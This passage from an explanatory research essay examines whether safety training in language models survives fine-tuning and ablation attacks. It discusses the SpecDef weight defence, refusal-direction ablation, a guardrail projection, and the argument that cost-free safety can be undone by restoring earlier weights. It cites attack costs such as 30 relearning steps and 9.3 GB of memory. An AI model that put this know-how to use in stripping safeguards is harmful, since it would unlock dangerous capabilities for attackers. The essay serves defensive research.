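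Rosati and colleagues tried this on a model with one defended layer and a multiplier of a billion. After they added three layers, the model relearned the biology in 30 steps. Squaring the multiplier only doubles the k that the attacker needs, so the attacker's work grows slowly.

Rosati and colleagues also defended every layer of a small, 360-million-parameter model. Without the defence, its refusals had disappeared within ten steps of harmful training. Undoing the defence made the model about four times larger at a multiplier of 100,000, and ten times larger at ten million. Even then, training needed only 9.3 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary gaming graphics card can provide. A large model would require more computing resources, but they expect this to deter only attackers with little skill or money.

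The theorem covers defences that use the weights to slow convergence, under standard assumptions about the rest of the network. Other kinds of defence might do better. Directional ablation, which involves no fine-tuning and falls outside the theorem, should work just as well after SpecDef as before, because the inserted matrix cancels the change and leaves the residual stream the same.

### Is there a way out of the dilemma?

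The results suggest that safety behaviour independent of capability is easy to add but also easy to remove. Safety seems to be durable only if it is tied to capability or if the model lacks the dangerous capability altogether.

If safety training didn't reduce capability at all, then the model before that training was equally capable and lacked the safety behaviour. Restoring the earlier weights would therefore remove the behaviour without reducing capability. This argument holds even if the network is nonlinear. A developer can make the necessary change to the weights hard to find, but can't make that change reduce capability.

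Removal cost, as defined here, counts only lost capability, but an attacker also needs computing power, data and skill. Safety with no alignment tax could therefore still be durable if finding a way to remove it took as much of these as training a new model. The algebra doesn't rule this out, but no method described here has come close. Attackers can find a refusal direction with a small set of prompts, and SpecDef requires only modest extra resources from an attacker who understands it.

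SpecDef also sacrifices the model's ability to learn new tasks, even though its benchmark scores hold, because it prevents harmless fine-tuning as effectively as harmful fine-tuning. In effect, it ties safety to capability, since trying to retrain the model destroys it. Rosati and colleagues hope that future versions could block fine-tuning on only certain kinds of data.

Safety and capability may sometimes be linked without anyone intending it. For example, Yamaguchi and colleagues' reasoning models did worse on hard problems after ablation removed their refusals. An attacker might accept that loss, and ablating a better direction might reduce it.

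A developer could also try to teach capability and safety behaviour together from the start of pretraining, so that training never produces an equally capable model without the safety behaviour. An attacker would then have no earlier version to restore, but might still find an unsafe model that was just as capable. Data filtering does something similar for knowledge. None of the methods here does this for refusal, so it remains unknown whether it would make refusal more durable.

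The guardrail comes closest to meeting both conditions, since it combined durable refusal with no measured loss of capability. It works only while someone trustworthy controls the training. This seriously limits its use against attackers, but not against the accidental damage that ordinary fine-tuning causes, because a company adapting a model to its own customers has no reason to switch the projection off. In the test with no harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of unsafe answers from 4.4% to 8.8%, while it was 2.8% with the guardrail.
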